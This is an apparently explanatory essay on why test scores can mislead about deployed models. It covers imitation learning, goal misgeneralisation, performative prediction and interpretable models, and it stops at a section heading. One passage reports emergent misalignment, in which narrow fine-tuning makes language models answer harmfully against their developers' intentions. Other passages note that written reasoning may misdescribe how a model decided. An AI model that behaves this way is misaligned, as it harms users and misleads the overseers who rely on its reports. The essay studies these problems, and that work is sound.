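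The usual illustration is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose the light lags the brake by one frame, and a 1,000-frame recording includes ten stops, each with 20 frames of braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 98% of frames. That is a higher score than a model given only the view of the road would get if it misjudged 5% of frames.

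The ranking reverses once the models drive. The light stays off until the car brakes, and the model that relies on it brakes only when the light is on, so it never brakes. Adding the dashboard to the model's view improved its open-loop score but made its driving unsafe. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern as low error on recorded actions with poor closed-loop performance.

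Removing the light would not always solve the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concerns models that receive several recent observations and learn to repeat the driver's previous action, which usually matches the next one. De Haan and colleagues propose having the model act in its environment to find out which features matter. They saw signs of causal confusion in natural imitation tasks, but tested their remedy only in simpler settings designed to mimic those tasks.

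### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent trained by reward can also fail by remaining skilful while pursuing the wrong target. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and the best-known example comes from the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, worth 10, by reaching a coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin. They counted runs that reached the end without the coin separately from runs in which the agent died or got stuck, because only the first kind shows that the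 agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal.

A success rate can hide which rule an agent learned. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava rather than from partly learning to seek the coin.

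### Narrow training in language models

Developers often *fine-tune* a language model, training it further on a small set of examples, and may expect its behaviour to change only on the subject of those examples. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model's answers harmful or otherwise contrary to its developers' intentions across a broad range of unrelated questions. Held-out examples of the narrow task would not reveal this, because a model that had changed only on that task could give the same answers.

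Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to look for training runs that avoided the broader misalignment. They found no strong run that fitted the training examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They also found that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

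These results complicate the idea that the random seed decides which of several equally good rules a model learns. Many kinds of broader behaviour may be compatible with the same narrow examples, but what the model learned earlier may steer training towards the same one each time. A developer who saw the same behaviour every time they retrained such a model could not conclude that it was the intended behaviour.

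### The reply from broad data

Defenders of matched testing can reply that many of these failures come from narrow training data. In the toy example, a single training X-ray with a cloudy patch and no marker would rule out the marker rule. CoinRun supports this, since agents pursued the coin more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go to coins anywhere.

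Broader pretraining also helps with images. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger network pretrained on JFT-300M, a much bigger image collection, before training on ImageNet. It scored 55.5% on the pixelated pictures and 52.0% on ObjectNet, while ResNet-50 scored 19.7% and 25.9%. Haynes found that when COVID-19 models were pretrained on related chest X-rays instead of ImageNet, their performance dropped less between datasets and they relied less on areas outside the lungs.

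Underspecification remained despite these gains. Thirty versions of the larger network shared the same pretraining and differed only in how the final stage began. Their standard deviation fell to 0.8 points on pixelated pictures, but on pictures with altered contrast it was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. Results on different stress tests were also mostly unrelated, so a developer could not assume that a network that did well on one kind of damage would do well on another.

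Added data can separate the competing rules only if they include cases on which those rules disagree. Pooling images from two hospital systems gave Zech and colleagues' network a new shortcut, although the pooled network still scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on either system alone (0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725, with overlapping margins of error). Selecting data carefully can help more than adding more of it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

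Even very broad data cannot reveal a shortcut that works everywhere the data come from. For example, the asthma rule held in records pooled from many hospitals.

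## The view that a deployed model changes the data it will meet

Data collected before a model's release, however broad, cannot include the cases the model will cause. This argument against relying on a fixed test set has two mathematical versions, one for models that take a sequence of actions and one for models that make predictions about people who respond to those predictions.

### How one error leads to others

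The usual open-loop test of a model trained by imitation uses held-out recordings to check how often the model agrees with the expert it copies. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, object that this assumes the model's future inputs will come from the same distribution as the recordings, although its own actions shape those inputs. They show that the model's errors can compound, and that the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length.

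Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs at most 1 if it goes wrong. A *state* is the situation at one step, such as a car's position and speed. In the states that the expert visits, the imitator chooses a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε. The bound then follows from three observations:

1. Until its first error, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is still in the kind of state that the test covered, so ε still applies.
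2. The imitator has T chances to make a first error, so the probability that it makes one at all is no more than Tε.
3. After that error, it may be in a state that the expert never visited. The test contains no information about what it does there, so in the worst case it loses every remaining step, which is at most T steps.

Multiplying the probability by the worst loss gives Tε × T = T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

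J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, π is the imitator and π* is the expert.

For example, a car might leave the road with probability ε = 0.01 at each step and be unable to return. The probability that it is still on the road after t steps is then 0.99ᵗ. Over 100 steps, the expected number spent off the road is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100, which is about 37. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected number would be 1.

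| Steps in the task | Steps lost if errors do not spread | Steps lost with no recovery | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

If the car cannot recover from an error, doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 roughly quadruples the loss. The growth slows on longer tasks because the car cannot lose more steps than the task contains. To bring the loss over 100 steps down to 1, the imitator would need an error rate of about 0.0002, one-fiftieth of its earlier rate.

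The car needn't have learned a wrong rule for this to happen, as it does in causal confusion. Ordinary small errors are enough.

Ross and colleagues note that the quadratic growth occurs in some real problems as well as in the bound. In one example, a program labels a sequence and uses each label to predict the next. Its error rate is ε when it receives the correct previous label, but in use it receives its own. With ε = 0.01, their formula for this case gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 labels. This is lower than 37 because a second error can cancel the first.

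In many tasks, a mistake does less harm. Suppose that after any single wrong action, an expert who took over would finish with a total cost at most u higher than if the action had been right. Ross and colleagues prove that the imitator's extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε, provided that ε is its error rate in the states it reaches itself. If u is 5 and the error rate is 1%, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 5. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is about as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

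An open-loop test measures the error rate in the expert's states, so it supplies neither of these numbers. Recordings of an expert who never leaves the road contain no evidence about how hard it is to return. Two imitators could both agree with the expert 99% of the time, yet one could lose 1 step and the other 37. This example doesn't show how often real tasks resemble the bad case, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) re-examines whether plain imitation has to lead to quadratic growth at all.

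### Training on the imitator's own states

If the trouble is that the expert never demonstrated what to do after a mistake, an obvious remedy is to let the imitator make mistakes and ask the expert what to do next. Ross and Bagnell had proposed two methods that move control gradually from the expert to the imitator. One of them trains a separate model for every step, which is impractical for long tasks. The other produces a random mixture of models, some worse than others. Ross and colleagues replaced these with *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", which ends with a single model:

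1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a model to copy the recorded actions.
2. Let the model do the task and record every state it reaches. The expert can take the controls for part of the time, so that an early, clumsy model does not spend the whole run in useless places.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of these states.
4. Add the states, with the expert's answers, to all the data from earlier rounds.
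5. Train a new model on the whole collection and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the model that does best on validation.

The data gradually come to cover the states that the model is likely to reach. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough data per round and a suitable loss, a number of rounds roughly proportional to T is enough to produce at least one model whose error rate on the states it reaches is close to ε_N, the error rate of the best single model on all the collected data. Its extra cost is at most about uTε_N, plus a constant. The guarantee is limited because ε_N can exceed the original ε. A simple model may copy an expert well on a clear road but be unable to do so in all the awkward positions that DAgger adds.

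They tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A simple linear model steered five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples. When all the laps came from the human expert, more data brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With Ross and Bagnell's mixture method, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. After 15 rounds, DAgger had produced a model that never fell off.

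Something similar happened in Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a plain imitator that ended up right against one had no example to follow and often got stuck. More recordings of the expert did not help, but models trained with DAgger met these situations during training and learned to get past them. The best version travelled an average of about 3,030 units on stages around 4,250 units long.

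The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the only feedback came from using each predicted letter to help identify the next. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Ross and colleagues note that the model's own output was only a small part of its input in this task. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much of a model's input results from its own output.

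Unlike ordinary training, DAgger requires someone to run a model that is not yet good and an expert to judge situations that the expert would have avoided. Neither is a problem in a video game, but doing this with a real car takes a simulator or a safety driver.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A model that only makes predictions can still affect its data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcomes they are about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), traces the word to the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I apologise" that perform an act rather than report one. In one of the survey's examples, a navigation app sends drivers down the fastest road after a concert, and if it sends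 enough of them, that road stops being the fastest.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The *distribution map* D assigns to every possible θ the distribution D(θ) of cases and outcomes that arises when people use that model. The *performative risk* is a model's average loss on the distribution that it produces:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)]

Here z is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the loss (the penalty for the model's error on that case) and E means the average. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the prediction and the cases. When ℓ counts errors, this average is R_D(f) in the earlier breakdown of the gap between test and use.

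A held-out test averages the same loss over a distribution that was fixed before anyone used the model. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, as it is for a program that labels old camera-trap photographs, the test estimates the performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of good model. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself:

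θ_S minimises E_{z∼D(θ_S)}[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ

If a developer releases this model, collects the resulting data and retrains on them, the same model comes back. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk:

θ_O minimises PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ

The optimal model is the one that performs best when each candidate is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can release one model and see whether retraining changes it, but to show that a model is optimal, they would need to know what data every alternative would have produced.

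### A forecast of loan defaults

Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants whose predicted risk of default is high. Higher interest makes a loan harder to repay, so predicting default makes it more likely. As an invented example, suppose that when the bank forecasts that θ per cent of a group of borrowers will default, on average 10 + 0.5θ per cent of them do.

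Before the bank uses any forecast, the average default rate is 10%. A forecast of 10% fits these records and has no systematic error on held-out records from the same period. Once the bank uses this forecast to set interest rates, the average default rate rises to 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15%. Retraining on the new records gives a forecast of 15%, and using that forecast raises the default rate to 17.5%.

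| Release | Forecast, coefficient 0.5 | Default rate that follows | Forecast, coefficient 1.2 | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |

With a coefficient of 0.5, the forecasts approach a stable point of 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Each retraining halves the remaining distance, so seven retrainings bring the forecast within 0.1 points of it. With a coefficient of 0.8, the stable point is 50 and the same precision takes 27 retrainings. That would take 27 years for a bank that waits a year before each retraining to see which loans fail.

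When the coefficient is above 1, each correction causes a larger change than the one it corrects. In the table, the forecast is 12 points too low after the first release and about 21 points too low after the fourth. The formula has no upper limit, though a real default rate cannot exceed 100%.

Each of these models would pass a held-out test, because its forecast at release equals the average of the latest records, and held-out cases from those records would show no bias. The bank also could not have worked out the coefficient from its original records. The average before the first release is 10% whether the coefficient is 0, 0.5 or 1.2, so the same data and test score are compatible with a forecast that stays accurate, one that eventually settles and one that never settles.

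### When retraining settles down

The general condition for convergence depends on three quantities. L measures how sensitive the population is, as the largest distance that the distribution of cases moves per unit of change in θ. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance one must move the cases to turn one distribution into the other. The second quantity, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when either the parameters or the case changes. The third, γ, is the least curvature of the loss, or how sharply the penalty rises as θ moves away from its best value. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

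ρ = Lβ/γ < 1

The data shift a lot after each release if the population is sensitive, but a sharply curved loss limits how much the best model changes in response. If the effect of the curvature is stronger, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ρ. For the bank's forecast with the loss ½(z − θ)², β and γ are both 1 and L is the coefficient, so ρ is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

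The direction of the response does not matter to this condition. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of travel times, where a forecast of a slow journey keeps drivers away and makes the journey faster. When the response opposes the forecast in this way, retraining overshoots and then moves back. If the bank's coefficient were −1, a forecast of 10 would produce an average of 0, a forecast of 0 would produce an average of 10, and retraining would alternate between the two forecasts forever.

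Perdomo and colleagues give examples showing that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the same threshold applies to gradient descent, which changes a model in small steps instead of refitting it completely. They also distinguish updating a model from releasing it, since only a release changes the data. In their experiments, releasing after every update generally worked better when people responded weakly to the model, while making many updates between releases worked better when they responded strongly.

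### Stable and optimal models

In the loan example, the stable forecast is also the optimal one. If the variance of outcomes does not depend on the forecast, the average squared error is that variance plus (10 − 0.5θ)², which is smallest at θ = 20. The forecast is then right on average, but twice as many borrowers default as before the bank used it. Neither definition reflects this increase, because the loss only penalises forecast errors.

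The two kinds of model can differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. The same example works with borrowers. Suppose they fall into two groups of equal size, A and B. The model predicts that a share 0.5 + θ of group A will repay, and 0.5 − θ of group B. The true shares are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ, so predicting a wider gap between the groups slightly widens the true gap.

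At the stable point, θ is 0.25, and the model correctly predicts that 75% of group A will repay. At the optimal point, θ is one third, and the model predicts that 83.3% will repay. Only 76.7% do, yet the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Exaggerating the difference between the groups makes each borrower's outcome a little more certain, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A developer who minimised performative risk could therefore get a model that scores well partly by making people more predictable.

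Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the population is not very sensitive to the deployed model and the loss function is sharply curved. If the two models are close enough, retraining until the model is stable gives nearly the lowest attainable forecast error.

### Credit scores that applicants can improve

Unlike the borrowers in these examples, some people try to influence the model. Lipton notes that applicants can raise their scores by opening new accounts, as well as through the higher credit limits already mentioned, and that neither step makes them better able to pay a debt. FICO, which produces a widely used American credit score, and the credit bureau Experian acknowledge that people can raise their scores in these ways, and even suggest guides to doing so.

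In an invented example, 4 of 100 borrowers who use a quarter of their credit limit default, as do 10 of 100 who use half. A model trained on these records gives the first group a risk of 4%. Half of the second group, including 5 people who will default, then get their limits doubled while their debts stay the same. They now use a quarter of their limit, so the first group grows to 150 people with 9 defaults, or 6%. If everyone in the second group did this, all 200 borrowers would look alike to the model, with a default rate of 7%. The same 14 people default in every case, but the model's figure of 4% is now too low for the first group, because its data does not distinguish the original members from those who joined.

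Perdomo and colleagues simulated this kind of response using records of 18,357 borrowers. Applicants could change three of ten features: the share of their credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of property loans. They changed each feature in proportion to the weight the model gave it, without changing their chance of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed their features only slightly in response to the model, and diverged when they changed them a lot. None of the gradient descent runs met the condition under which Perdomo and colleagues had then proved convergence, but some converged anyway, so retraining can succeed even when such a condition is not met.

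Applicants' deliberate responses to a model can be harder to deal with than the effect of interest rates on default. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank might handle the interest-rate effect by predicting default separately for each rate it could charge. But applicants who respond to the model itself change what its inputs indicate about them. If people learn to manipulate a feature, a retrained model may give it less weight. They then have less reason to manipulate it, and the feature may become informative again.

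### What theory from 2026 adds

Until recently, most convergence guarantees applied only below the threshold ρ = 1, and it was unclear whether a better method than retraining could find stable models above it. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that just above the threshold, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game that no player would gain by changing alone. Nobody knows an efficient method for either problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The problem is this hard even with squared error and a population that responds linearly, as in the loan example.

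This applies to the worst cases, which have many parameters. With only one parameter, a developer who knew the response could solve for the stable point directly. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient method that works when ρ is very slightly above 1. They caution against forcing ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss, because this can remove the stable models worth finding.

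Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. They consider *no-regret* methods, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If a developer runs such a method, keeps every model it releases and picks one at random for each use, the mixture is approximately stable, and the approximation improves with the number of rounds. This result requires no assumption about how people respond, and it holds even when they react to the whole history of released models.

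The lack of assumptions matters because real responses can be abrupt. Many institutions act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite schools in Wisconsin that help students who score below a cutoff, where the chances of graduating jump at that score. In such cases, a stable model may not exist. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below ½, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all outcomes so far, starting from a forecast of 1, gives 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, which approaches ½.

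The mixture of these forecasts is nearly stable, because half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, and no fixed forecast would have done better on them than ½. Yet each forecast is wrong by about ½. Convergence to stability means that retraining offers no further improvement on the data the models produce, but errors in use can still be large.

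## The view that a model's reasons must be examined before release

Retraining corrects a model with data from people it has already affected. A bank that learns this way loses money on bad loans, but a hospital would learn that the asthma rule was dangerous from patients' deaths. Supporters of a fourth view want someone to find such rules before release by examining how the model reaches its predictions. In a talk on machine learning in healthcare, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients, with thousands of good clinical features and an AUC of 0.95 on the test set. He argued that a hospital could safely use it only if a human expert could first understand and edit it.

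The argument has five steps:

1. A test contains only cases that someone thought to collect. The pneumonia test included no patients treated at home.
2. The score depends only on the model's predictions and the right answers, as Lipton points out. A bad rule that gives the right answers on the collected cases therefore scores as well as a good one.
3. An account of the rule also covers cases outside the test. "Asthma lowers the risk" describes what the model will predict for an asthmatic patient at home, although the data include no such patient.
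4. A person may know things that the data do not record, such as how quickly hospitals treat asthma, and can work out from them where the rule will fail.
5. Someone with that knowledge should therefore examine the rule before release, and correct it or hold the model back.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third works only if the account describes the model accurately, and the fourth works only if the reader knows the relevant fact and sees that it matters.

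### Kinds of explanation

A *readable model* is one whose calculation a person can follow, so it needs no separate explanation. Readers can find rules that nobody suspected, because they see all of the model's rules.

A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method, applied after training to a model that people can't read directly. Lipton describes several forms. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image where a small change would most affect the output. Other methods fit a simple linear model to the opaque model's predictions near one case, show which training cases the model treats as most similar, or train a second model to put reasons into words. A saliency map could show that an X-ray model responds to the metal marker in the corner. But the map describes only one image, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

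Researchers can also study the numbers that a network computes internally. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as a patient's sex, from these numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites them as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches a concept. With these methods, researchers could find that a model represents something that never appears in its outputs. They can then alter the relevant numbers to see whether the output changes.

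Language models can also write out their reasoning as they work towards an answer. Reading it takes no special tools, and a bad reason may appear in plain words. But the written reasoning is itself an output of the model and need not describe how the model reached its answer. Lipton makes the same point about people, who may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another.

### Additive models with pairwise terms

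The most developed readable models for tables of data are additive. An ordinary additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, noted that such models were much less accurate than models in which features can interact, and proposed adding a small number of pairs. Caruana and colleagues applied this method to the pneumonia data. Their model has the form

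log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for feature j and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of two features, which a heat map can display. The left-hand side is the *log odds*, a scale on which risks add up.

The training program first built the curves from many small decision trees. It then ranked all 1,035 pairs of the 46 pneumonia features by how well they accounted for the remaining errors and kept the best 10, so the whole model consists of 56 graphs. The team repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data to show how much each graph varied.

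Each prediction is a sum that anyone can check. A baseline risk of 10% is −2.20 in log odds. The age curve adds about 0.35 for a patient of 86, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the temperature adds exactly 1 and the other graphs add nothing, the total is −0.85, or a risk of about 30%. If the patient also has asthma and the asthma graph subtracts 0.22, in line with the 20% lower odds that Lengerich and colleagues later estimated, the predicted risk falls to about 26%.

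An expert can repair this by setting the asthma graph to zero, which brings the prediction back to 30%, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. With an asthma value of +0.5, for example, the prediction would be 41%. The expert has to choose that value by judgement because it cannot be learned from the data.

Removing one graph leaves the others unchanged, and because each graph averages zero over the training patients, it does not bias the predictions overall. Deleting the asthma column and retraining has less predictable effects. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature changes the graphs of features correlated with it, so the graph for wheezing, for example, might pick up part of the asthma pattern.

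The graphs also revealed problems that the original study had missed, including the lower risks with chronic lung disease and chest pain that Lengerich and colleagues later measured. The team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, the code for a rate that was normal or not measured. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital that entered a true rate of 75 would give the model a value that never appeared in its training data, and a test set coded the same way would not reveal the problem.

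Readable models are attractive mainly because they help people find problems they didn't know to look for. Caruana and colleagues say that the Pittsburgh team could have fixed how the neural networks handled asthma, for instance by removing that feature, but could not have fixed a similar pattern that nobody suspected, say about pregnant women.

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate additive model first and then letting experts prune or extend it, even if their changes make it less accurate.

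### The cost in accuracy

On the pneumonia data, readability cost nothing. Caruana and colleagues compared their models by AUC on that task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
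| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many decision trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readmission models learned from 195,901 patients in 2011 and 2012 and faced 100,823 patients from 2013, so this comparison includes a year's shift.

More recent comparisons are mixed. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested the current version of the method, the *explainable boosting machine*, on 24 real datasets. Its average AUC was 0.9080, compared with 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost, two widely used programs that combine many decision trees. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the explainable boosting machine ranked ahead of XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets after a pretrained model helped choose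 the feature pairs.

*TabArena* (2025), a larger benchmark, is less favourable. It gives the tuned explainable boosting machine an Elo rating of 1,292 and LightGBM 1,532. By the usual Elo formula, the readable model would win about one comparison in five. Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins but not by how much, so the differences in accuracy may still be small.

Opaque models have also improved since then. In the leaderboard published in *TabAbax* (2026), the best model pretrained on tables has 1,957 points and LightGBM has 1,410. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developers of one such model, also puts pretrained models well ahead of the older tree-based methods. A readable model can still be as accurate as any other on a particular dataset, but a developer can no longer assume that it will be.

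### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She says a post-hoc explanation cannot be fully faithful, because one that matched the model exactly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are.

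Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well can misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then fit many of the outputs, even though the first model does not use race. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. Someone who relied on such an explanation would look for the model's failures in the wrong places.

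Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin presents two saliency maps of one photograph, one explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a transverse flute. The maps look almost the same, because they show which parts of the photograph the network uses but not how it uses them.

Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced a list of three rules with similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong,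 about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Using readable models can improve accuracy over time. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

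Rudin expects accurate readable models to exist because, if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably readable. D'Amour and colleagues treat this same fact, which underlies underspecification, as a danger. Rudin sees it as an opportunity because an expert can choose among the models without losing accuracy. Both can be right, but her argument makes a readable model likely and doesn't guarantee one.

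Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and expert time, and that companies can profit from keeping a model secret. She suggests that regulators could forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does, so developers of large language models have to rely on the other kinds of explanation.

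### Lipton's doubts about readability

Lipton questions whether "interpretable" refers to a single property. He separates three kinds of transparency, in which a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time, each part has an intuitive meaning, or the training method has known properties, such as always reaching the same solution. A linear model with thousands of inputs lacks the first kind, and a small neural network could be easier to work through.

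The additive readmission model had 4,456 terms, too many to hold in mind, although a doctor can read the graph of any one term. The team found that often fewer than 100 terms mattered for a given patient, but a reviewer who looks only at the largest terms could miss a dangerous small one. Krishnamoorthy counted the separate values that a reviewer would have to inspect, and found an average of 2,278 in the explainable boosting machines and 1,674 in the XGBoost models. These counts are not directly comparable, because neighbouring values on a curve are easier to take in than scattered branches of trees.

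A part can also be easy to read and easy to misunderstand. Lipton notes that the association between flu and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes features such as old age. In an invented example, vaccination halves the risk in both age groups:

| Group | Vaccinated | Flu cases | Unvaccinated | Flu cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
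| Younger people | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

A model that predicts flu without accounting for age would give vaccination a weight that makes it look harmful, because older people are more likely both to be vaccinated and to catch flu. Even a reader who can see the weight could wrongly conclude that vaccines raise the risk of flu. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that their graphs show correlations and that experts must work out the causes.

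Lipton also warns that a developer who designs post-hoc explanations to satisfy people may end up training a system to give plausible but misleading reasons. He compares this with college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has sometimes disguised discrimination. He advises anyone who claims interpretability to state which kind they mean and show evidence for it.

### Three standards for an explanation

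A recent position paper makes that demand more specific. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explaining a model can count as a way of evaluating it, provided that the claims meet three standards:

- A *falsifiable* claim is one that a targeted test or intervention could prove wrong. Developers need this to trace a known fault to its cause and repair it.
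- A *reproducible* claim holds up across repeated runs and small changes, and on inputs unlike those that suggested it. Without this, an apparent flaw in the model's reasoning may be noise.
- A *predictive* claim says in advance how the model will behave under new conditions, so that developers can look for failures nobody has yet seen.

The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that one neuron, a unit in the network, controls the choice of the masculine form. In a toy training set where all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing gender by profession, which may be an unwanted bias, but if it represents "male", the neuron's activity is no evidence of bias. Both interpretations fit the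 training data equally well, just as the patch rule and the marker rule fitted the four X-rays.

Explanations of a model's behaviour can also fail under distribution shift. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which a sparse autoencoder trained on chat conversations found a feature linked to refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when researchers gave the same model ordinary web text.

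They rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, which base the answer on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how the model weights parts of its input | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

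These ratings are the paper's own judgements, not results from a new experiment. The standards can be applied to a single claim, so they are useful even to someone who would rate the methods differently.

### Testing the claim "this model relies on asthma"

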